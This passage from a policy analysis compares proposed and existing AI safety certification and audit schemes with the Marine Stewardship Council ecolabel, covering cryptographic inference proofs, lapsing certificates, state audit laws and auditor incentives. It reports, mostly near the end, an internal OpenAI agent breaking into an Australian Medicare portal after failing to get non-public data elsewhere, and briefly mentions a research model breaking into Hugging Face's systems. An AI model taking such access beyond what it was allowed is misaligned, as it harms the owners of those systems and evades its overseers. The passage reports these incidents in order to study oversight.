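Attestation also replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chipmaker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia does not claim to protect the H100 against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because a provider with a motive to cheat may have the chip in its own building. Song adds that the method works only on particular processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

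### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach to an answer a proof that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind that hides the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve can handle a 400-billion-parameter model and that each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. But by default, a proof checks only one token. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal system needs to process the same input.

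Proofs from Solberg's own system, Sable, cover a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. For models with about 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The chance of a false proof passing is negligible. But Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

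Sable also works only if the provider runs a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. For one model, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time. A certifier would have to test the whole-number version, or the proofs would show that users were receiving a model nobody had audited.

Proving every answer would be expensive, but an auditor could request proofs for a random sample of answers the provider had already sent. If the provider swapped the model for 10% of its answers, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. At Sable's price, 29 proofs of that length would cost about $1.86. The provider would need to keep the records needed to produce the proofs, and the licence would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

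Checking only part of each calculation also saves money. Song's FlashProve-Next does this and lets the provider keep its normal software, and its commitment covers hidden instructions as well as weights. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

### Certificates that lapse when something changes

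Fish stocks and fleets usually change slowly enough for the MSC's yearly audits to work, but AI services can change much faster. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at that average rate, about 58% would change at least once between yearly audits. The actual rates varied widely between providers, from about two changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none detected at OpenAI.

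Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that remain valid only while stated assumptions hold. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how the product reaches users, and would define which changes require a new review. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and use software to monitor the service continuously.

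For a chatbot, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The developer redesigns the website | None |
| The host quantizes the model | Stays valid for 14 days while the certifier repeats the main tests |
| The developer switches off the filter for questions about weapons | Lapses at once |
| The monitoring software stops reporting | Lapses after 48 hours unless the developer restores it |

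Under the MSC's system, a certifier has to notice a problem and decide to suspend the certificate. With these rules, the certificate can lapse before anyone finds a problem, and the developer then has to show that the change is harmless. An online label could also disappear the day the certificate lapses, whereas a printed label stays on a box of fish fingers for as long as the box is on sale.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. Rules that are too sensitive may lead developers to delay security fixes to keep the label, but if the rules are too lax, a series of small updates could produce a very different model without triggering a review. The monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues can miss this gradual change because it compares each day's readings with the previous day's. A certifier should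 also compare them with readings from the day of certification.

### What a scheme could run today

For models with public weights, a certifier could already publish the hash of the approved version and run regular text comparisons. *DiFR* (2025) describes another check, which requires nothing from the provider. The auditor asks for the model's most likely answer and replays the request on a trusted copy. The certifier could also use random proofs for models of the size Sable supports, if the provider agrees to run the whole-number version.

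For closed models, the certifier could record reference answers during the audit and later test the public service through ordinary accounts. Hosts with suitable chips could add attestation. Keeping logs would be a simpler start. According to noze, logs are the evidence companies can currently provide from working services, but Amazon's Bedrock hosting service leaves request logging off by default. A label licence could require companies to turn logging on.

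Routine proofs for the answers of closed frontier models are further away. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which few companies would accept for every request.

Testing answers from outside cannot reach models that a developer uses only internally, so a certifier would have to check those inside the company.

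## AI certificates that exist and schemes that have been proposed

In 2021 Cihon and colleagues found no programme that certified how companies develop AI. By December 2026 companies could get certificates for how they obtain training data and how they manage risk. Three American states had also passed laws to approve or require independent AI auditors. Each scheme has only some features of the Marine Stewardship Council's design.

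### Consent for training data

Generative AI learns to produce text, images or music from large collections of other people's work, often without permission. Fairly Trained, a non-profit set up in January 2024, certifies companies that got permission. According to its launch announcement, it first certified nine companies, which made images, music and singing voices. They included the image company BRIA AI but no frontier developer. Fairly Trained later certified language and speech models too.

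Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires training data to come from a contract with a rights holder, an open licence that allows the use, the public domain or the developer itself. The developer must also have robust ways of checking who holds the rights and recording which data went into each model. A developer that relies on fair use, an American exception to copyright, cannot qualify.

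The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on, and to any model that generated some of its training data. Otherwise a company could train on the output of a model that had learned from unlicensed songs. But a licence from a record label or image library counts as consent, so the developer does not have to ask each musician or photographer.

Fairly Trained writes the standard, assesses the applicants and awards the certificate. Under the planned Danish label that Cihon and colleagues criticised, one body would also have filled all three roles. Fairly Trained evaluates a written submission, may ask for more information and repeats the evaluation every year. Its published procedure does not mention inspecting the applicant's computers, so it might well not notice if a company left a dataset out of its submission.

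Fairly Trained's fees also give it a reason to approve applicants. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and, if it passes, $6,000 a year, so over five years Fairly Trained earns $30,500 from a successful applicant and $500 from a rejected one. But no holder pays more than $6,000 a year, so Fairly Trained would lose little income by expelling a famous one. Its supporters include Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, which would have good reason to complain if it certified a company that had copied their work.

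### A certificate for managing risk

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI certificate with the best-known holders. Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, published the underlying standard in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. The certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations.

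ISO/IEC 42001 certification separates roles in the same way as the Marine Stewardship Council's scheme. ISO and the IEC write the requirements but do not inspect anyone. Companies hire private certifiers, which since 2025 have had to meet their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In January 2026, the British body, UKAS, accredited the British Standards Institution as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

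But the certificate covers the company's management system, meaning its procedures for handling risk, not the safety of its models. As CEPA puts it, the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. The fisheries standard would be similar if the MSC kept its third principle, on management, and dropped the two on fish stocks and the wider environment. The haddock fishery described earlier averaged 85 for management, so under that standard it would have passed even if it had been killing far too many seabirds.

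OpenAI holds the certificate, but one of its research models still broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company can have sound procedures but a flawed barrier around its models, so the certificate is not evidence that a developer can contain them.

The certificate is still useful because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have a procedure and keep records, and an auditor needs both to test how fast the developer responds to an alert. An AI safety label could make the certificate an entry requirement and add its own tests and drills.

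European standards bodies published a related standard in July 2026 for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. This gives companies a legal reason to follow it, whether or not their customers care.

### Product safety and insurance

UL 3115 covers products with AI built in and comes from UL Solutions, a company that tests the safety of consumer and industrial products. Until the manufacturer updates the software, the buyer has the same hardware, instructions and filters that the laboratory tested, so certifying a finished product avoids some of the problems of certifying a model.

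AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its owner, the AI Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance, which could give a standard owner a stronger reason to be strict than the MSC has. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover an agent for up to $1 million of damage. If careful audits keep the yearly chance of a full claim at 2%, the insurer expects to pay out $20,000 a year. If lenient audits let in agents with an 8% chance, it expects to pay out $80,000, which is more than it charges. The MSC still collects its royalty when a certified fishery is harming its stock, until someone notices the harm.

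The incentive stops at the policy limit. If the agent caused $500 million of damage, the insurer would still pay only $1 million, and it would pay nothing for harm the policy excluded. Insurance therefore suits failures that are fairly common and have a price, such as a sales agent promising customers refunds they are not due. It does much less to discourage rare disasters, which frontier developers' safety frameworks mainly address.

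Insurers have also been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company and one for UL Solutions, so these firms may gain business if governments follow the advice.

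### A label modelled on Fairtrade

The proposal closest to an ecolabel is the Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024). It takes Fairtrade as its model and proposes a label for AI systems that people use directly, such as chatbots. The Forum carries out the work of an intergovernmental partnership that 54 states have endorsed.

An independent non-profit would write the standard, with half of its representatives from the Global South. A company would first assess itself, mainly to learn what the standard requires. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard the MSC's certifiers follow, would then decide whether to certify the company. A fee from certified companies could fund the scheme. The result would be a pass or fail, because shoppers and government purchasing offices can use that more easily than a score.

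The Forum gives AI companies and governments only a "symbolic" role in running the scheme. It argues that giving them more power would risk capture, but that shutting them out could provoke a backlash and lead them to found a rival label. The history of organic food supports the worry about capture, and the MSC's founders acted on the worry about exclusion when they gave up control. Companies that know their role is only symbolic may not be satisfied with it.

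Most of the criteria for the company concern how it is run. It would have to commit publicly to human rights, pay everyone who works on the system fairly, publish an assessment of environmental effects, protect whistleblowers, and give representatives of the public real power over decisions. The system would have to serve a public purpose, protect privacy, avoid discrimination, and be fair to the creators of its training data.

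The criteria do not include safety or risk management. The Forum expects openness and public participation to let outsiders decide together which risks are acceptable. It wants to reward beneficial systems as well as reduce risks, and it assumes that a focus on the public interest will also make advanced AI less dangerous.

This premise is doubtful for the most capable models. A cooperative with excellent working conditions could release a model that helps someone break into a power station's computers, and openness would not help much if nobody had tested the model for that ability. The label might be a good guide to how a company treats people, but a buyer could easily mistake "public interest AI" for a statement about safety.

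The criteria may also be too broad. The Forum reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends standards that address a single issue, and that most of the existing schemes it studied do so. A label that covers wages, energy use, privacy and company governance needs auditors with many kinds of expertise, and a company that does very well in most of these areas could fail in one. The Forum presented its paper as exploratory and invited others to carry out the project.

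### Protection in court for certified developers

A label works only if companies want it, and shoppers may not pay more for a certified chatbot, so some proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits instead. The best-known is California's SB 813, which began in 2025 as a plan for private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The state's attorney general would have approved each certifier for three years at a time, based on its plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over models.

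The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 text as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, includes a milder early one. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

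Such protection could be worth far more than a higher price. If a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and certification would halve that, the label benefit is $5 million a year. With a 10% yearly chance of exposure and δ at 0.9, the earlier condition implies that honest compliance pays if it costs up to about $2.35 million a year, assuming that a developer caught cheating loses only the certificate.

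But the threat of damages also gives developers a reason to be careful, and protection from lawsuits weakens that reason. Suppose a new safeguard costs $6 million a year and would prevent all of the harm. Without certification, the developer avoids $10 million in damages by installing it. With certification, it avoids only $5 million, so it leaves the safeguard out unless the standard requires it. The protection therefore works well if the standard is complete and kept up to date, but it can make the public less safe if the standard lags behind. Revisions can be slow, as with the MSC's latest, which will have taken about ten years.

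Supporters can reply that courts are slow too, and that many victims of AI failures could never prove what happened inside a developer. If so, the threat of damages is already weak, and a certifier with access to the company might do more good. But a developer that rarely loses in court also gains little from protection against liability.

California's legislature dropped the presumption and rewrote the bill several times. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) would have created a seven-member state commission to write two kinds of standard, one for complying with the law and a harder one for going well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and the final text does not include the commission.

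The governor signed the law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By the start of 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension must include misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each approved verifier must report annually on its methods and funding.

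Developers do not have to hire an auditor. The law does not create a label, and the state must announce that it is not endorsing any AI system. The only part of the legal shield that remains is a clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Because the clause concerns only the fact that an audit took place, it does not guarantee any benefit to a developer that did well, and the injured person's lawyers may also use a bad audit as evidence.

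The law may still help buyers identify competent auditors, but it gives developers little new reason to hire them now that the benefit SB 813 was originally designed around is mostly gone.

### Other states and Congress

Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five verifiers. Pluribus News reports that the programme will run for four years. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate it.

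Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for such laws and sponsored SB 813, says that in the pilot the state sets safety goals, each verifier develops its own technical criteria, and companies choose whether to have their products verified. Companies whose products pass get a seal of approval and what Fathom calls evidentiary support if someone sues them.

This scheme is closer to the MSC's than California's law is, because it includes a seal that companies can show to customers. But each verifier would write criteria as well as apply them. Five verifiers could set five different pass marks, and a developer could pick the lowest. If all five award the same seal, buyers will not know which pass mark a product met. The department could prevent this by setting a common minimum or requiring the seal to name the verifier.

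As introduced, an Ohio bill would go further by having the attorney general license verifiers and by creating a presumption against liability for harm caused by a verified model, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead directed a legislative commission to study such a scheme first and report by 1 November 2026.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that a federal centre for AI standards would approve the verifiers. Audits would take place twice a year. The two have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a bill in the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

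The federal draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. Without that protection, a small audit firm might refuse to examine a developer whose mistakes could bankrupt the firm. But an auditor that can't be sued has less to lose from a careless report. After studying TRUSTe's privacy seal, Edelman wanted certifiers to be liable for negligent certificates. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they act in good faith and follow established best practice.

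### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any important departures, assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. State officials can read all of it, and the public gets a summary.

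A fishery or timber company can leave an ecolabel scheme if it finds its certifier too strict, a problem that ecolabels have never solved. The Illinois audit solves it by being compulsory. A frontier developer can escape the audit only by ceasing to be covered by the law, so the auditor can be strict without driving developers out of the scheme.

The weak part of this scheme is the standard, because each developer writes its own. The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, security, governance and the use of models inside the company, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. A developer that promises a great deal and falls slightly short may therefore get a worse report than a rival that promises little and delivers it. The MSC would have the same problem if each fishery set its own pass mark. Developers might respond by making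 their promises vaguer, which would leave auditors less to check.

Illinois's frontier AI safety law also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, update them every month and summarise the reports for directors every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Employees know about omissions that an auditor would probably miss, such as a dataset or training run missing from the official records. If they feel able to report these, a developer that misleads its auditor is more likely to be exposed.

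### Who would check the auditors

Several earlier attempts to require AI audits in California failed. Trade associations opposing one bill called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as a sign that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits. Yet auditors are unlikely to hire and train staff until somebody needs their services.

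California has started by regulating auditors. A companion to SB 813, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, auditors must register before they can sell audits of compliance with state AI law. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Illinois requires its first audits a year earlier, so developers there may have to choose auditors before California's register exists.

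An earlier version of the California bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and a general rule against relationships that would impair independence. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer after the audit therefore has some reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between auditor and developer.

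They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Assurance Services International plays a similar role for the MSC, but it is a private organisation without government authority.

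Accreditation would have tiers and specialities. An auditor might be qualified to examine a developer's computer security but not its tests for biological weapons. Auditing firms could form consortia to cover all the specialities. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

Isman's evidence on timber certifiers supports close supervision of auditors, but their number matters too. If only three firms are qualified to audit frontier developers and the law requires an audit every year, the overseer may hesitate to suspend one of them, just as a standard owner with few licensees may hesitate to expel a large one. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, which would make it easier to suspend one.

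### Who would pay them

SB 813 allows a verifier to accept payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but a verifier that wants the developer to hire it again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat had.

Brundage and colleagues call the search for alternatives urgent. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed that governments fund independent evaluators directly or arrange a common pool. The evaluators could publish their concerns, except for confidential information.

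| How the money reaches the auditor | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company pays an auditor it chose | MSC, ISO/IEC 42001, California's law | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| The applicant pays the standard owner, which also does the assessment | Fairly Trained | The owner earns more from a pass |
| A common pool pays | Gujarat experiment, Anthropic's proposal | A company that still chooses its auditor can still choose a lenient one |
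| The government pays | Anthropic's proposal | Budgets can change with the government |

A pool need not be expensive. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that the simplest kind of frontier audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 0.06% to 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that Illinois covers. A royalty of 0.3%, the lowest rate in the MSC's scale, would raise $1.5 million from the same developer, enough for at least two such audits a year. More thorough audits would cost more, but the largest developers also have far more revenue.

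The body that runs the pool should also assign the auditors. Otherwise a developer could still reward a lenient firm by choosing it again, even though the pool pays the fee. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few firms have the expertise and some may already work for a rival developer. Assigning each auditor for about three years would also give it less reason to seek the developer's goodwill.

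### Refusals and suspensions

A certificate is more believable if some applicants fail to get it and some holders lose it. The American laws are too new to have produced examples of either, since Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and California has until 2028 to publish its criteria. Fairly Trained's launch announcement names its first nine holders, but that list does not show how many applicants failed. The closest thing to a scandal is the unproven allegations against Delve, which concern older certificates for information security.

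Even a record with no suspensions would be weak evidence for a small scheme. The MSC has about one suspended fishery for every 16 certified ones. If a strict AI scheme had six holders and each had a one-in-16 chance of being suspended, there would be a 68% chance that none were suspended. A new scheme could earn trust sooner by publishing its refusals, the faults its auditors found and the deadlines it set for correcting them.

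### The schemes beside the MSC

| Scheme | Who sets the requirements | Who audits | Who checks the auditors | What the holder gets | Link to what users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC | MSC | Accredited certifiers | Assurance Services International | Blue label, for a fee and royalty | Chain of custody |
| Fairly Trained | Fairly Trained | Fairly Trained | Nobody, in its published procedure | Certificate, for a yearly fee | Covers earlier models and data, but not later products |
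| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC | Private certifiers | National accreditation bodies | Certificate for a management system | None |
| Forum's proposal | Independent non-profit | Accredited certifiers | Accreditation body | "Public interest AI" label | Certifies the system people use |
| California | State approves verifiers, which propose their own methods | Approved verifiers | State agency | Evidence for use in court | None |
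| Connecticut | State sets goals and verifiers write criteria | Up to five approved verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection | Seal and support in lawsuits | None in the official summary |
| Illinois | State law and the developer's own framework | Auditor hired by the developer | State sets rules on competence and conflicts | Audit report with a public summary | None |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Developers' own claims, the law and best practice | Accredited auditors | "Auditor of auditors" | Audit report with an assurance level | Monitoring, with findings that lapse after important changes |

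The schemes most often lack a chain of custody. Nearly all have someone to write requirements and someone to check them, and most provide for supervising the auditors. Only Brundage and colleagues propose to keep checking that the service matches what the auditors examined. Under most of the others, a developer could replace the model the day after the audit without its customers knowing.

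## Who would want an AI safety label and what losing it would cost

A certificate can be accurate and still change nothing if no buyer asks for it. The first ecolabels in the United States nearly failed for this reason, although shoppers had seemed eager for them in polls at the time.

### Two American labels that few shoppers used

*Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023) traces the history of two rival labels that started in 1989. Green Seal, a non-profit, wrote a standard for each kind of product, such as paint or cleaning fluid, and certified products that met every requirement in it. SCS, a company that now also audits fisheries for the MSC, mostly certified single claims, such as "10% recycled content".

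In a survey that year, 89% of Americans said they were concerned about the environmental impact of what they bought. In another survey a year later, 47% of customers dismissed environmental claims as gimmicks. By 1994, two years after publishing its first standards, Green Seal had certified products from only nine companies, even though people who care about a quality and distrust sellers' claims about it should be ideal customers for a label.

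Green Seal's former president blamed shoppers, who did not buy what they had told pollsters they would. Green Seal also had no advertising budget and relied on free public service announcements, so many shoppers had probably never heard of it. SCS tried to give people more information by introducing a "report card" with a bar graph of a product's environmental effects. Critics found it too complicated for shoppers, and by 1998 SCS had renamed it and aimed it more at institutions.

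Both organisations did much better with institutions. A school district that buys cleaning fluid for a hundred buildings can write a purchasing rule once and apply it for years. If the rule names a label, staff don't have to evaluate each product themselves. A manufacturer without the label may then lose the whole contract, which matters far more to it than the few cents at stake when a shopper ignores the label on one bottle.

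This market took a long time to develop. The American government began working on a policy of buying greener products in 1993. In 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was still telling federal agencies not to rely completely on private labels, and it declined to publish a list of approved ones. It first recommended specific labels, including some from Green Seal and SCS, in 2016. Until certification grew rapidly in the 2000s, Green Seal relied mainly on contracts to advise institutions for income. More than 100 federal, state and local purchasing policies now name its label, and Stewart attributes most of the demand for the label to such policies.

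The MSC's label appears on products that shoppers buy, but large buyers have also contributed much to its success. Its founders wanted supermarkets' support from the start, and a supermarket that decides to stock only certified cod makes that choice for all its customers. An AI label would probably need large buyers too. If Green Seal's history is a guide, it would also need enough money to operate for years before it attracted them.

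### Whom people accept as a certifier

Consumers may still matter to an AI label because companies and governments care what the public thinks. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch tested which kinds of certifier people approve of. In their pilot study, 302 people each rated certification by a government body, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and a commercial firm, as well as a company's own declaration and no certification. People generally gave no certification low approval, so the researchers dropped that option from the main study.

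The main study included 404 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers picked the UK partly because trust in government is low there, making it a hard place to confirm the preference for government certifiers that the pilot had suggested. Participants watched a short video about AI and read that the certifier would test each system against international standards for fairness and transparency. Each person considered only one type of certifier and rated it for eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing, predicting crime, reading medical scans and pricing insurance.

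| Certifier | Average approval, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Government body | 4.79 |
| NGO | 4.47 |
| Commercial firm | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Approval was significantly higher for the government than for commercial firms or companies that certified themselves, by about 0.6 points (roughly 0.4 standard deviations). This difference came from the uses in health and public safety. For social and financial decisions, the type of certifier made no significant difference. The NGO's score did not differ significantly from any other.

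Participants approved of commercial certifiers no more than of companies that checked themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the MSC, which relies mostly on commercial firms. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not have understood the difference. All participants also read that the certifier would apply the same standards, so they may have assumed that the checks would be equally good. The MSC partly avoids this problem because its label carries a non-profit's name, and few shoppers will ever learn which firm did the audit.

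Surveys that Blösser and Weihrauch cite found governments among the least trusted bodies to develop AI. People can distrust a government as a developer of AI and still prefer it as an inspector without contradicting themselves. But the experiment measured approval, not willingness to pay or to change products, and given Green Seal's experience it would be rash to predict either from approval. The experiment's examples were decisions about individuals, such as the price of a mortgage, and did not include a frontier developer's precautions against theft or loss of control.

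### What a certificate could be worth to a developer

The condition for honest compliance gives a rough estimate of how much the label must be worth. Suppose real compliance costs a developer $10 million a year, cheating has a 10% yearly chance of exposure, δ is 0.9, and an exposed developer loses only the label. Complying is then at least as profitable as cheating if the label brings in at least $21 million a year in extra profit. If a fifth of revenue is profit, the label must win or keep about $106 million of sales a year. That is a lot for a small developer, but a large one could lose that much if a few big customers left.

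Business customers are the most likely source of this money. Several leading developers hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which they would have little reason to buy if no customer cared about it. But business customers mostly want to protect themselves. A bank will ask whether a chatbot could leak its clients' data, and has much less reason to ask whether the developer's unreleased models could break into someone else's server. A label that covered both risks might attract business customers because it covered data leaks. Its owner would have to stop developers from dropping the other requirement, perhaps by refusing to certify data protection alone.

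Governments also buy AI, and they have more reason than a bank to think about the public. In the United States, a cloud service generally has to pass a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme before federal agencies use it. In August 2025 the programme began giving priority to AI services such as chatbots. The requirement carries weight because the government is a large customer, but it is meant to protect the government's own data and doesn't test whether a model is dangerous. An agency could add an AI safety certificate to this process.

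A procurement office cannot easily require a label that no developer has, because it would have nothing to buy, and developers have little reason to pay for a label that no office requires. Green Seal had the same problem and overcame it partly by helping agencies write their policies. A government could speed up adoption by announcing that it will require a certificate in three years, or by giving certified bidders a few extra points when it compares offers. Once every leading developer had the label, none would win extra business from it, but any developer that dropped it would still lose business.

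Insurers could offer certified developers lower premiums. If a developer paid $30 million a year for cover and got 10% off, it would save $3 million, well short of the $21 million in the example. Insurers would have more influence if they refused to cover uncertified developers and if customers or the law required developers to be insured. That looks unlikely while some insurers are trying to exclude AI risks altogether.

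Legal recognition may be the most valuable benefit for developers that sell in Europe. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models and lets them follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The code, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter under which developers of the most capable models keep a safety framework, seek outside evaluations in most cases and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

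The Commission promised signatories of its code more legal certainty and less paperwork, which was evidently enough to persuade most leading developers to sign within weeks. Signing is a promise, and no certifier checks applicants first, so the code is not a label. A private certificate would offer some of the same benefit only if the Commission accepted its audits as evidence of compliance. That would also give the Commission a say in how strict the audits are, which could help stop the standard owner from relaxing them.

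### When each licensee pays a sixth of the bills

A valuable label deters cheating only if its owner is willing to take it away. By the earlier calculation, expelling a known cheat pays only if the cheat's share of royalties is no more than the chance of exposure multiplied by the share of royalties the owner would lose in a scandal. An AI label might have about six frontier developers as licensees.

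If the six developers paid equal royalties, expelling one would cost the label's owner 17% of its income. In practice, the largest developer might pay 40% of the royalties and the smallest 4%. The table shows how damaging a scandal would have to be for the owner to gain by expelling each of them.

| Cheat's share of royalties | Royalties a scandal must cost, if the yearly chance of exposure is 10% | The same, if the chance is 50% |
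|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 8% |
| 17% | More than 100%, so expulsion never pays | 33% |
| 40% | More than 100%, so expulsion never pays | 80% |

The label's owner would therefore have a reason to be strict with the smallest developer and lenient with the largest, whose mistakes could do the most harm. A principled owner might expel a large developer anyway, but would then have to cut its own staff while handling a crisis.

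One remedy is a flat levy. Suppose the owner divides a $12 million budget equally among six licensees, so each pays $2 million. If the owner expels one, the remaining five pay $2.4 million each and the owner loses no revenue. This works better than a fixed fee per licensee, which the owner would lose with each expulsion. But $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion, so smaller developers might stay out. If three of the six left, the rest would pay $4 million each, and some of them might leave too.

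A government grant on top of royalties would protect the owner from bankruptcy, but leniency would remain as profitable as before. If the grant covers half the budget whatever happens, the owner can survive the loss of its largest licensee. It still gives up 40% of its royalties by expelling that developer, and still risks the same share of them in a scandal. To change that, the grant would have to replace royalties altogether or depend on how well the owner enforces its rules. A government that pays for the label can also press the owner, for example to go easy on a national champion.

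Insurers that funded the label would have a reason to be strict, at least about harm within their policy limits. But an insurer that already covers a developer may prefer to settle a problem quietly, because a public suspension could encourage claims.

The owner could also license deployers, the companies that build products on the developers' models. Thousands of them might pay royalties, much as fish packers do. But if 40% of them used the suspended developer's model, they would lose the label too, and the owner would again lose 40% of its royalties, assuming deployers were of similar size. It would lose less if deployers could switch to another certified model, as a packer can buy haddock from another fishery. If half of the affected deployers switched quickly, the loss would fall to 20%. The suspended developer would lose those customers to its rivals, which is the penalty that losing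 the label is supposed to carry.

A wider base of deployers therefore helps most if changing models is easy. The licence could make it easier by giving deployers a few weeks to switch before their own labels lapsed. The drawback of having more deployers is that the certifier would have more products to check, since it would have to confirm which model each one uses.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

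In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case is a useful test for a label because the victim had not asked the agent to do anything, and neither the victim nor OpenAI knew what had happened for weeks.

Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files,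 listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or deleted anything.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
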